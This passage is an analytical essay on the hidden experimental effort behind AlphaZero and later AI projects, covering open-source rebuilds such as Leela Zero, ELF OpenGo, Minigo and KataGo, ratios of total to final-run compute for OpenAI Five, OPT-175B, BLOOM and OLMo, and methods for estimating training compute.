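AlphaZero is evidence that the settings are not extremely delicate, because nearly the same ones worked in three different games. DeepMind's large computing budget may have helped, since longer training can partly make up for poor settings. The experiments on small boards probably exaggerate how much settings matter at DeepMind's scale, though a gain of 200 Elo on the full-size board is hard to dismiss.

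DeepMind changed only one search setting between games, the one that controls exploration noise. Before each search in self-play, the program mixes the network's move probabilities (75%) with random noise (25%). A parameter called α determines how evenly the noise spreads over the moves. A low α puts most of the noise on a few moves, chosen afresh for each search. DeepMind used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) uses a similar rule for an Othello program, setting α to 10 divided by the number of legal moves, with a maximum of 1.

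Spread evenly over 250 moves in Go, the noise would add only 0.1% to the probability of each, too little for the search to look seriously at a move the network considers bad. Weiner, Montañez and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, use a formula for how concentrated the noise is on average:

average entropy = ψ(αB + 1) − ψ(α + 1)

B is the number of legal moves, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With DeepMind's values, the noise is about as concentrated as an even split among 13 moves in chess, 18 in shogi and 14 in Go. Choosing α this way requires at least a rough idea of how many moves a position allows, and DeepMind listed this among the domain knowledge AlphaZero uses.

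Weiner and colleagues also trained programs to play Connect 4 with ten values of α. The best won about 45% of their games, compared with 32% for programs with almost even noise, though the researchers say more tests are needed to establish significance. In one set of experiments in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023), training with this kind of noise improved the measure of bad decisions by a factor of 3.6 ± 1.2. Too much noise does harm because the program then learns from weaker play, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains.

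### What AlphaGo's success was evidence for

The day before the match with Lee Sedol began, the policy researcher Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo's progress was less sudden than it looked. Earlier Go programs came from small teams with modest hardware, so he thought a fair comparison had to adjust for computing, data and effort. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was at most slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Adding hardware alone took it from about 2200 Elo to well over 3000. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its Go program.

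Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts had thought play as strong as AlphaGo's was at least ten years away. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion, and noted that a 2011 extrapolation by Hiroshi Yamashita had predicted superhuman Go within four years, missing by only one year. He acknowledged that AlphaGo might still have come a few years ahead of the trend.

The case for adjusting for hardware is strong, because DeepMind published ratings for many hardware configurations. Adjusting for effort is harder, because we can only guess how long the project lasted and what share of their time people gave it. If 15 to 20 people worked full time for one or two years, the total would be 15 to 40 researcher-years, which overlaps with the estimate of 25 to 50 for Deep Blue.

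The tuning paper, published later, strengthens Brundage's case. On DeepMind's chart, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui is rated at about 3100 Elo and the one that beat Lee Sedol at about 3700. If both measured rounds of search tuning fell between those matches, their combined gain of 197 Elo would be about a third of the difference. The move from GPUs to TPUs also made AlphaGo much stronger, according to Chen and colleagues, and an outsider might have attributed the gains from both tuning and hardware to better ideas.

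Brundage's point about data looks weaker since AlphaGo Zero. He had written that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind trained a version without them. Using no human games, AlphaGo Zero trained by self-play for three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for foom, the idea that a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson had argued against foom because he thought capable systems need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies. AlphaGo Zero seemed to need neither, since it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and had a simpler architecture than its predecessors, yet was stronger. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Go programs had gone from no match for professionals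 to far beyond them in about two years.

Silver and Hassabis give Yudkowsky some support, since they credit the change of algorithm with most of AlphaGo Zero's gain in power and efficiency. But a simple design can take many attempts to find. DeepMind dropped rollouts after tuning several versions that used them, and much of the AlphaGo Zero team had worked on the original program. The 4 TPUs he cites are the hardware it used to play, and the three days are the length of one training run, so neither figure includes the earlier experiments.

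The ratings also rose in stages. AlphaGo Master, which came between the Lee match and AlphaGo Zero, reached about 4800 Elo, and AlphaGo Zero finished a little above 5000. This is still very fast progress by one laboratory, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that Google's chips might explain why others could not match it. But this staged progress is much weaker evidence that a small team could make a similar leap with a few trials.

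Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. Most broadly useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, so he thought its complexity was better evidence about general AI than any one narrow program. This argument is about the range of tasks a system can do, so a complete log of DeepMind's trials would barely affect it. AlphaZero was more relevant because within two months it extended the method to chess and shogi with almost no changes, although these are also games with exact rules that a program can simulate perfectly.

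In an earlier exchange, Hanson had asked those who expect sudden gains to compile data on software innovations, including how much each achieved for the effort it took. DeepMind's papers give the gains in detail but include too little about the effort to calculate a ratio of gain to effort.

It is also uncertain how smoothly AlphaGo improved inside DeepMind. In the two design iterations that were tuned, the untuned version still won more than a third of its games against the tuned one, so the next-best program was close behind in those cases. Gains of about 100 Elo at a time suggest that staff saw the program improve in moderate steps. However, there are no ratings for the designs they abandoned, so a much larger jump between two of them remains possible.

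## Rebuilding AlphaZero from the papers, 2018–2020

Within weeks of the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017, outsiders began trying to rebuild the program. Each setting they had to guess or find by experiment was one that DeepMind must have chosen but didn't report. These unreported choices are a sample of the unpublished work, but a biased one, because people rebuilding a finished design don't have to try the designs its developer abandoned.

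The rebuilders also made their own programming errors, which are not evidence about DeepMind's papers. Several projects kept records detailed enough to distinguish these errors from problems caused by the papers in most cases.

### Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

The AlphaGo Zero paper gave the number of self-play games but not the hardware that played them. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written a Go engine called Leela, tried to estimate what repeating the work would take. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, timed the network on a consumer graphics card at about 9.3 seconds per move, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. The strongest version had trained on 29 million games, so at 200 moves per game the total was:

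29,000,000 × 200 × 9.3 seconds ≈ 1,700 years

He had first guessed 7 years, based on the 64 GPUs in the paper, so he concluded that DeepMind must have used far more machines for self-play. At 0.4 seconds per move, playing the games one after another would take about 73 years. Finishing them in 40 days would require about 670 machines, if each played one game at a time.

Pascutto then started Leela Zero, which used volunteers' computers to play the games. Leela Zero follows the paper closely but adds an input plane to correct a flaw in DeepMind's design that made the edge of the board easier for Black to detect than for White. The program became superhuman. Bugs slowed the first 10–15% of its training, as David Wu (2019) notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, and at various points it learned from games by Facebook's stronger program, ELF OpenGo.

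Gary Linscott, who had built Fishtest for Stockfish, adapted Leela Zero to chess, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. After two months the new engine played at a rating of about 2700 on good hardware, but in the spring of 2018 its strength began to fluctuate and fall. Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) records the investigation. The developers found that the engine ignored two inputs in the training data, one of them the counter for the 50-move rule. Fixing this helped only briefly.

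The larger problem was that the network was overfitting, or memorising its training examples. Volunteers produced about 160,000 games a day, or 21.6 million positions, but training went through 307.2 million positions a day. So the network trained on each position 14 times on average, when the developers thought it should do so about once. One developer proposed copying DeepMind's settings wherever possible, because nobody on the project had enough computing power to find better ones.

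DeepMind had not published all of AlphaZero's settings. Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018) explains that when the project restarted training in August 2018, it set the search constant c to 5, the value from the original AlphaGo, because the two later papers did not give one. DeepMind's fuller AlphaZero paper came out that December. The volunteers learned from it that AlphaZero, unlike their own engine, added randomness to its choice of moves only in the first 15 moves of a training game and treated untried moves as losses in its search. In May 2019 their engine beat Stockfish by 53½ to 46½ in the final of a leading computer chess championship.

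### ELF OpenGo

Facebook began its rebuild early in 2018 and released a first version in May. This prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The team could not reproduce it, though, because they had changed the code while it was training.

The final version in *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used 2,000 GPUs for 16 days and was about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype. If all seven authors worked full time from January 2018 until the paper appeared in February 2019, they put in about 7.5 researcher-years, compared with the 15 to 40 estimated for the original AlphaGo. This figure excludes the work on an older Facebook Go engine and training platform that the team reused.

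The team reported that neither the AlphaGo Zero paper nor the AlphaZero paper gave c or the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that sends parallel searches down different paths. The AlphaZero paper also omitted the number of recent games kept for training.

To check c, Tian and colleagues compared values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in training runs up to a third as long as the main one, and 1.5 was clearly the best. If all three runs used the full-size network, checking this one number could have taken about as much computing as the main run. But c did not need to be exact. Another team rebuilding the Go program saw no real difference between 0.8 and 2.

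Tian and colleagues also used their rebuild to measure the effect of one of DeepMind's design changes. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after it had won at least 55% of 400 test games, whereas AlphaZero used every new network immediately. They trained two small programs for 12 hours on the same hardware, one with the test and one without, and the one without it won 100 games to 0. Dropping the test made self-play more than five times faster on Facebook's machines, so the advantage might have been smaller on DeepMind's.

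The team once accidentally trained with the policy term at 1/362 of its proper weight, and the program still reached the level of a strong amateur. Errors like this are hard to notice because the system can keep improving despite them.

### Minigo

Minigo's developers ran into this problem repeatedly. They were Go enthusiasts independent of DeepMind, with some computing resources from Google. Their log, *Results*, describes 14 runs, starting in November 2017. The first, on a 9×9 board, improved quickly even though its batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network on a steady scale, was entirely wrong. The code didn't work on the full-size board, though the developers had taken the quick improvement as a sign that it would.

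In the second run, they mistimed the learning-rate cuts by a factor of ten. They halted the third after finding a data-handling bug that had left the network learning from something close to noise. The fifth stalled soon after a learning-rate cut, and they spent the rest of the run changing settings to find out why.

By version 10, in September 2018, the developers had matched the published method as closely as they could. The program trained on 22 million games and reached professional strength, but it was still weaker than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

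The main missing detail was the value that the search gives a move before trying it. The paper set this value to 0, which means an even game on a scale from −1 to 1 but a loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Readers still disagreed about which scale the paper meant after one of its main authors replied on a mailing list. Minigo had been using the average value of the preceding position. In version 11 its developers tried zero as an even game, found training unstable, and stopped after three days. During version 14 they learned from a Leela Chess Zero forum that DeepMind had treated untried moves as losses. They did the same, and the program became much stronger.

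The team's paper, *Minigo* (2019), reports that a ten-day run on 800 TPUs, or 22 TPU-years, produced a program about level with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Version 9, which could not beat Leela Zero, had already used about 600 TPUs for two weeks, or 23 TPU-years. The project therefore used at least twice the compute of the successful run, not counting the other versions.

### KataGo's 50-fold saving

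Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo to reduce the computation AlphaZero's method required, not to copy it exactly. KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, a total of 1.4 GPU-years. It then won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, which had needed about 74 GPU-years to reach its final version.

KataGo's first run, which lasted one week, had major bugs. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that after these were fixed, a new run on slightly less hardware passed the first run's strength in just over three days.

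To find out where the saving came from, Wu did training runs of about two days, each with one change removed, and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Change | How it works | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will own each point of the board, and the final score | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | Summaries of the whole board feed into the network's local calculations | 1.60× |
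| Go-specific inputs | The network receives information such as which stones an opponent can capture | 1.55× |
| Varied search length | A quarter of the moves get a long search and the rest a short one | 1.37× |
| Opponent's reply | The network also predicts the next move | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration | The search gives unusual moves extra visits, then removes most of these from the training data | 1.25× |

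The ownership targets help because a game's result is a single piece of information, which doesn't directly show which part of the board the network misjudged. Predicting the owner of every point gives the network an error for each area. Varying the search length helps because short searches let games finish sooner, producing more results to learn from, while long searches still provide good examples of which moves to choose.

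The six factors multiply to a saving of about 9.1 times, well short of 50. Wu thinks this is an underestimate, because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it in stages, so early games took little compute. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from more efficient software.

The two Go-specific changes account for a factor of about 2.6 and the four general ones for about 3.6. AlphaZero therefore needed part of its computation because it used almost no knowledge of Go. Even KataGo was not fully optimised, because Wu could do only a few test runs and mostly guessed the weights of the new training terms.

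### The computing compared

| Program | People | Main training run | Chip-years | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero in Go (2017 preprint) | 13 authors | 5,000 TPUs for 34 hours | 19 TPU-years | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |
| ELF OpenGo | 7 authors | 2,000 GPUs for 16 days | 88 GPU-years | stronger than the prototype that beat professionals 20–0 |
| Minigo | a group of enthusiasts | 800 TPUs for 10 days | 22 TPU-years | about level with ELF OpenGo |
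| Leela Zero | Pascutto and volunteers | several years on volunteers' computers | very roughly 14 GPU-years to match KataGo | later versions well above ELF OpenGo |
| Leela Chess Zero | Linscott and volunteers | several runs from 2018 | unknown | beat Stockfish in 2019 |
| KataGo | 1 author | up to 28 GPUs for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years | slightly above ELF OpenGo |

The estimate for Leela Zero comes from Wu's finding that KataGo was about ten times as efficient. It excludes the computing used to generate the games borrowed from ELF OpenGo.

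GPU-years and TPU-years are hard to compare. Tian and colleagues measured one of their GPUs at roughly half the speed of one AlphaGo Zero self-play worker, but they also cited an image-recognition benchmark on which one TPU matched about eight GPUs. AlphaZero's 19 TPU-years could therefore equal about 40 to 150 GPU-years, a range that includes ELF OpenGo's 88. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go run at 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to three days of training rather than the 34 hours used for the 19 TPU-year figure.

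### What a rebuild can bound

Knowing that the goal is reachable affects how a team rebuilding a system interprets failure. When version 10 of Minigo stopped improving, its developers assumed that they were missing something, because AlphaZero was supposed to be at least as strong as its rivals. They kept experimenting until they found it. Without DeepMind's result, a team could have concluded that the method had reached its limit and given up.

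Rebuilders also start with the main idea, and later ones can have better chips and help from earlier ones. Leela Zero used games from Facebook, and Minigo took a crucial setting from the chess project. In December 2018, Matthew Lai of DeepMind answered rebuilders' questions in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018). With these advantages, a rebuild takes less effort than the original discovery.

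Inexperience adds to the effort of a rebuild. A professional team might have avoided reusing each chess position 14 times or training for weeks with faulty code. Nobody can say how much effort to subtract for this, because DeepMind has not published its own bugs and failed runs.

The effort a rebuild took is therefore a strict lower bound on the original effort only if the rebuilders were at least as efficient as the original team. A rebuild's compute is also a poor estimate of the compute used in the original training run. Even if one TPU is counted as only one GPU, KataGo's compute underestimates that of AlphaZero's Go run by a factor of about 14. KataGo does set an upper bound on the training compute needed to reach its strength once the method is public. The bound applies only to that strength, since later KataGo networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much, according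 to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

The records also suggest that exploration takes, as a rough minimum, as much compute as the final run. Minigo's earlier runs used at least as much as its successful one. KataGo's one-week run and ten two-day comparison runs probably took about 600 GPU-days, against 513 for the main run, although many of the comparison runs tested Wu's own additions. DeepMind also had to find the basic method, so it probably used more compute for exploration than for final runs across its three Go programs. AlphaZero, taken by itself, may be an exception because it inherited AlphaGo Zero's search settings.

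Finally, DeepMind must have made a choice wherever the rebuilders found a gap, including c, the virtual loss and the value of untried moves. The gaps give a minimum for the number of choices, but not for the number of trials behind each one. Rebuilding also doesn't reveal the designs DeepMind abandoned. For example, none of the rebuilders had to discover that Go programs could do without rollouts.

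## Projects that counted their runs, 2018–2025

The teams that rebuilt AlphaZero learned roughly how much compute it takes to train a working design, but DeepMind never published how much it used to find that design. A few other developers have recorded both amounts for their own models. Dividing a project's total compute by the compute of its final training run gives a ratio that outsiders can use as a rough guide when a developer has published nothing.

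### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI trained it by self-play in a single ten-month run. Only 180 days of that were training, because the team sometimes had to restart or go back to an earlier version.

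During the run, the team enlarged the network, gave it more information about Dota 2 and let it take new kinds of action. Valve, the game's publisher, also released new versions, which the program had to learn in order to face human players. Starting again after every change would have been too slow and expensive, so the team used a method it called surgery, which edits a trained network to fit the new design while preserving the network's skill.

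Surgery can add a unit to a layer without changing how the program plays. Suppose the layer has two units with outputs of 3 and 5, and the next layer computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. The new unit starts with random incoming weights, so it might output 0.7, but its outgoing weight is zero. The next layer now computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 0.7, which is still 11. Further training can then change the zero to a useful value. For some other changes, surgery could preserve the old behaviour only approximately.

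The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries, and many other attempts failed. Its published list has entries for 15 dates, some covering several changes. The list leaves out surgeries that the team reversed after training went wrong, so outsiders can't count all the design iterations even for this project.

After beating the champions, the team trained a new program, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun took two months and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues give the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 of these when it beat the champions, and Rerun used 150 ± 5:

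770 / 150 ≈ 5.1

With the margins of error, the ratio lies between about 4.6 and 5.7. It is probably too low as a measure of the whole search, because the 770 excludes small studies, false starts and any training before the last restart from scratch. Rerun also ended up stronger than OpenAI Five, so matching OpenAI Five would have taken less than 150. On the other hand, some of the 770 was used to keep up with Valve's updates, which most AI projects don't have to do.

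Both figures cover only the chips that adjusted the parameters, which accounted for about 30% of the computing bill. Most of the rest was spent on playing the training games. Leaving this out affects the ratio less than the figures themselves, as long as the bill was split similarly in the two runs.

Surgery kept the ratio down. Twenty separate two-month runs would have taken 40 months and, at Rerun's rate, 3,000 petaflop/s-days, which is 20 times Rerun's compute. Berner and colleagues think they would have made fewer changes in that case.

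The paper credits 14 people with developing and training OpenAI Five. If they all worked on it full time for the ten months, that comes to about 12 researcher-years, a little below the 15 to 40 estimated for AlphaGo. The estimate excludes the team's earlier work on a one-against-one version.

### 4,789 jobs for one paper

LISA, a much smaller language-processing model that Emma Strubell and others published in 2018, had a far higher ratio. It labels the grammatical structure of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of every training job run to develop it.

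The project ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days as part of 123 grid searches, which try combinations of hyperparameter values. The shortest job crashed after three minutes and the longest ran for nine days. All the jobs together used 9,998 GPU-days, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running constantly for six months.

| | GPU-hours | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 120 | $52–175 |
| Tuning for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | $1,238–4,205 |
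| All 4,789 jobs | 239,942 | $103,000–350,000 |

The whole LISA project took about 2,000 times as much computing as training one model. But using LISA on new data would require tuning it first, and the project took only 83 times as much computing as that tuning. The paper may also have needed several final models, which would bring the first ratio below 2,000.

### The OPT-175B logbook

Nobody could afford thousands of full-size trials of a very large language model. Meta built OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, to match OpenAI's GPT-3, and released the logbook its engineers kept during training. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) say they wanted to disclose the human work as well as the compute.

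Training used 992 GPUs for about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the network. Across both kinds of restart, the team removed over 100 machines.

When the training error suddenly shot up, the engineers usually went back to an earlier copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. They also tried a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, describes how the team gave up on an early full-scale attempt, run 11, and started a new series with run 12.

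Zhang and colleagues suggest why other developers leave such details out of their papers. To find out whether a change made during a run helped, a team would have to repeat the run without it, which is far too expensive for a model this large. The developers may therefore not know which changes mattered.

These interruptions can also mislead an outsider who estimates compute from hardware and dates. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes based partly on the 114-page logbook, gives the training compute as 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the duration as 56 to 63 days. At the highest speed Meta reported, 147 trillion operations per second per chip, the 992 chips would have needed 34 days. Multiplying the number of chips by that speed and the calendar time would therefore give an estimate 65–85% too high.

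Interruptions were common on other projects too. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports 466 in 54 days when Meta later trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. That is about nine a day, compared with about two for OPT-175B, but the rate per GPU was roughly a third of OPT-175B's. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers taking turns on call to restart jobs by hand. They lost less progress with a 123-billion-parameter model than with an earlier 104-billion-parameter one, which they trained while their software was still under development.

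Being on call takes little labour compared with designing a system like AlphaGo. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock for 63 days would take about 1,500 hours, a little less than a researcher-year.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that ablations, baselines and downtime roughly doubled the total cost. Much of the added cost may not have been exploration, because they use "baselines" for the smaller OPT models, which Meta also released. These range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and total about 120 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times the amount of text, so if all the models trained on the same amount, the smaller ones together took about 69% as much compute as the largest. That would leave only about 30% of the largest model's compute for ablations and downtime. The team avoided much of the search for an architecture and hyperparameters by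 largely copying those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

### BLOOM and OLMo

BLOOM, another open model of about GPT-3's size, came from BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, estimated that all the project's computing used 1,163 MWh of electricity, including 433 MWh for the final run. The project therefore used about 2.7 times as much electricity as the final run alone.

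The largest of the other items was a 104-billion-parameter model, a single trial at more than half the final size. It used 23% of the total energy, over a third of what remained after the final model. Models of about 1 billion parameters took 14%, and evaluation took 4%. BigScience also released some of the smaller models. If all the energy in the 1-billion category went into released models, the ratio falls to about 2.

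The ratio of total to final-run compute also depends on the unit. BigScience used 3.46 million GPU-hours in all and 1.08 million for the final run, a ratio of 3.2. But nearly two-thirds of the total hours were on an older chip with about 40% of the newer one's peak speed. The ratio would probably be close to 2 if measured in FLOP.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has published accounts for two generations of its open OLMo models. The first, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. The institute made 813 development runs to choose hyperparameters and data mixtures and to make training more stable. These runs used 459 MWh and the full training runs used 913 MWh, so the ratio of total energy to full-training energy is 1.5. The 913 MWh includes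 about 84 MWh for unreleased models trained for internal experiments. Counting those as exploratory raises the ratio to about 1.7.

The ratio of total GPU-hours to those spent on final runs was much higher for Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report 8.34 million GPU-hours in total and 1.49 million for final runs, a ratio of 5.6. Generating synthetic data took another 4.87 million GPU-hours on different, less powerful chips. With this included and everything measured in energy, the ratio is 6.3.

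The balance between experiments and final runs varied by stage:

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Development share | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general text | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training on selected data, including tests of data mixtures | 97.5% | 40 |
| Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 97.1% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers | 91–93% | 11–14 |

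Final runs in the later stages are short, so a team can try many versions. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in development costs since the earlier models to the growing number of stages, each with its own settings and data to choose. The added stages can't fully explain the rise, because the ratio for pre-training alone was 3.2, about twice the ratio for the entire earlier project.

Development's share rose more than the 2026 paper suggests. The paper compares 82% for Olmo 3 with about 50% for the earlier models, but in the 2025 account, development used about 50% as much energy as final training, or about a third of the total.

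### Why the ratios differ

The table also includes Moshi, the speech model whose developer, Kyutai, opened its training logs.

| Project | Total ÷ final run | Unit | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, first account | 1.5 | energy | development and full runs, against the full runs of the whole series |
| OPT-175B | about 2 | overall cost | ablations, smaller models and downtime added to the largest model |
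| BLOOM | 2.7 | energy | all BigScience computing, against the 176-billion-parameter model |
| OpenAI Five | 5.1 | FLOP | the ten-month run, against Rerun |
| Olmo 3 | 5.6 | GPU-hours | all stages except generating synthetic data, against the final runs |
| Moshi | over 25 | compute | the whole project, including safety analyses, against final training |
| LISA | 2,000 | GPU-hours | all 4,789 jobs, against one trained model |

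Much of the variation comes from the size of the trials. If a project makes n trials and each takes on average a fraction s of the final run's compute, then:

total ÷ final run = 1 + n × s

An average LISA job took 50 GPU-hours, 42% of the 120 needed to train one model, so thousands of jobs produced a very high ratio. The 813 OLMo development runs averaged 0.56 MWh, while the largest final model took 230 MWh, about 400 times as much. The institute ran many of its experiments on small models to predict how larger ones would perform. If each development run had used 42% of the largest model's energy, the ratio for that model would have been over 340.

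An outsider therefore can't work out from the ratio alone how many attempts a developer made. A ratio of 2 could come from one wasted full-size run or from 1,000 trials at a thousandth of the size.

The ratio also depended on how much of the design was new. OPT-175B followed a published recipe and had a low ratio, while Kyutai had to develop much of Moshi's speech component itself. Sharing development among several models also lowers the ratio. The first OLMo account divides development among at least seven released models, whereas the BLOOM figure assigns all of it to one.

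### Who publishes their logs

Developers who publish such records may differ from those who don't. Meta and BigScience were following GPT-3, so they could skip much of the search that OpenAI had to do. A company at the frontier has no finished design to copy and has more money for experiments, which should raise its ratio. But its final runs are also larger, and its experienced staff may waste fewer trials than those at a new laboratory like Kyutai, which would lower the ratio.

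Failed projects are missing altogether, because no ratio can be calculated without a final model to divide by. Strubell and colleagues, for example, studied their own project, which had won a best-paper award at a leading conference.

Morrison and colleagues note that Olmo 3's development share of 82% is within the 77–90% range implied by Denain and Wu's estimates for three companies. This is some evidence that published logs are not wildly unrepresentative, although the company figures measure spending across whole firms. The share for the institute's previous generation of models was 33%, far below that range.

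For a large language model with a mostly familiar design, a ratio between 2 and 6 is a reasonable first guess. It should be higher if the developer had to invent a major component, or if post-training was a large part of the work. There are too few records to put a probability on that range.

### Reporting results against search effort

Even a complete count of trials doesn't show how much the search improved the result. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) proposed that researchers report the expected best score from n trials, for different values of n. They argued that a single test score is not enough to decide which of two models is better, because one may just have been tuned more.

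Suppose a team tries five random settings, which score 70, 71, 72, 74 and 78. A paper would normally report only the 78. To estimate what a team with two trials should expect, take all ten possible pairs and average the better score in each. The better score is 71 in one pair, 72 in two, 74 in three and 78 in four:

(1 × 71 + 2 × 72 + 3 × 74 + 4 × 78) / 10 = 74.9

By the same method, the expected best score is 73.0 for one trial, 76.2 for three and 78 for all five. A rival method that reliably scores 75 without any tuning would therefore be the better choice for anyone who can run only one or two trials, but not for anyone who can run three. Dodge and colleagues also used their approach to estimate the computation needed to reach a given accuracy, and found that the estimates for recently published results ranged from hours to weeks.

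Their original calculation gives slightly lower numbers because it allows the same trial to count twice. In this example it gives 74.5 for two trials and 76.5 for five. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimator is biased toward low values, and they derived an unbiased alternative.

An outsider can't work out the number of trials from the final score, because the best score rises too slowly as trials are added. If trial scores follow a bell curve, the expected best is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average after 10 trials, 2.5 after 100 and 3.2 after 1,000. Small differences in score therefore correspond to large differences in the number of trials, and the outsider would also need to know the average and spread of the trial scores.

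The second-best score would help more. On the same assumption, the expected gap between the best and second-best scores is about 0.67 standard deviations after 5 trials and 0.36 after 100. This supports the idea that a long search usually leaves close runners-up, though the gap varies a lot between searches.

These calculations assume independent trials, as in a random search over hyperparameters, but design iterations are seldom independent. The OpenAI Five team made each change to a network that already contained the earlier ones, so its first and twentieth surgeries were not draws from the same distribution.

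## Estimating training compute as papers said less, 2018–2026

A ratio of total to final-run compute is useful only to someone who can estimate the final run's compute. In the 2010s, outsiders could often calculate that from the paper. By 2023, some leading developers no longer published the necessary details, so outsiders turned to leaks, satellite images and test scores.

### OpenAI's estimates of 2018

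Systematic outside estimates of training compute began in 2018 with an OpenAI analysis best known as *AI and Compute*, though its web page is now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. The analysis covers well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, doubling about every 3.4 months.

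OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations in a network where the paper gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For some systems it could use both methods. It aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, and in most cases it confirmed the figure with the paper's authors. The figures below are in petaflop/s-days.

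| System | Counting operations | Chips and time | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

The methods agree well, but the developers described all of these systems in detail. Unlike the other rows, the last one covers the training of 12,800 networks in an automated search for a good design, so nearly all of its compute is exploratory.

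Even in 2018, training compute was harder to estimate for commercial systems. For one translation system, OpenAI knew the hardware and training time only for a research version. The production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, with one pass through it instead of ten, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied the research version's compute by √(10 × 100), or about 32. This guess alone could make the estimate wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

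### From chips and running time

Epoch AI now maintains the largest public database of such estimates, covering more than 3,200 AI systems. Its hardware method uses the same formula as OpenAI's:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its methods, applies this to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had disclosed that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100 being a type of Nvidia chip. Its peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second, and there are 86,400 seconds in a day:

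2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The 0.3 is an assumed utilisation. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 50%, the estimate for ImageGPT would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

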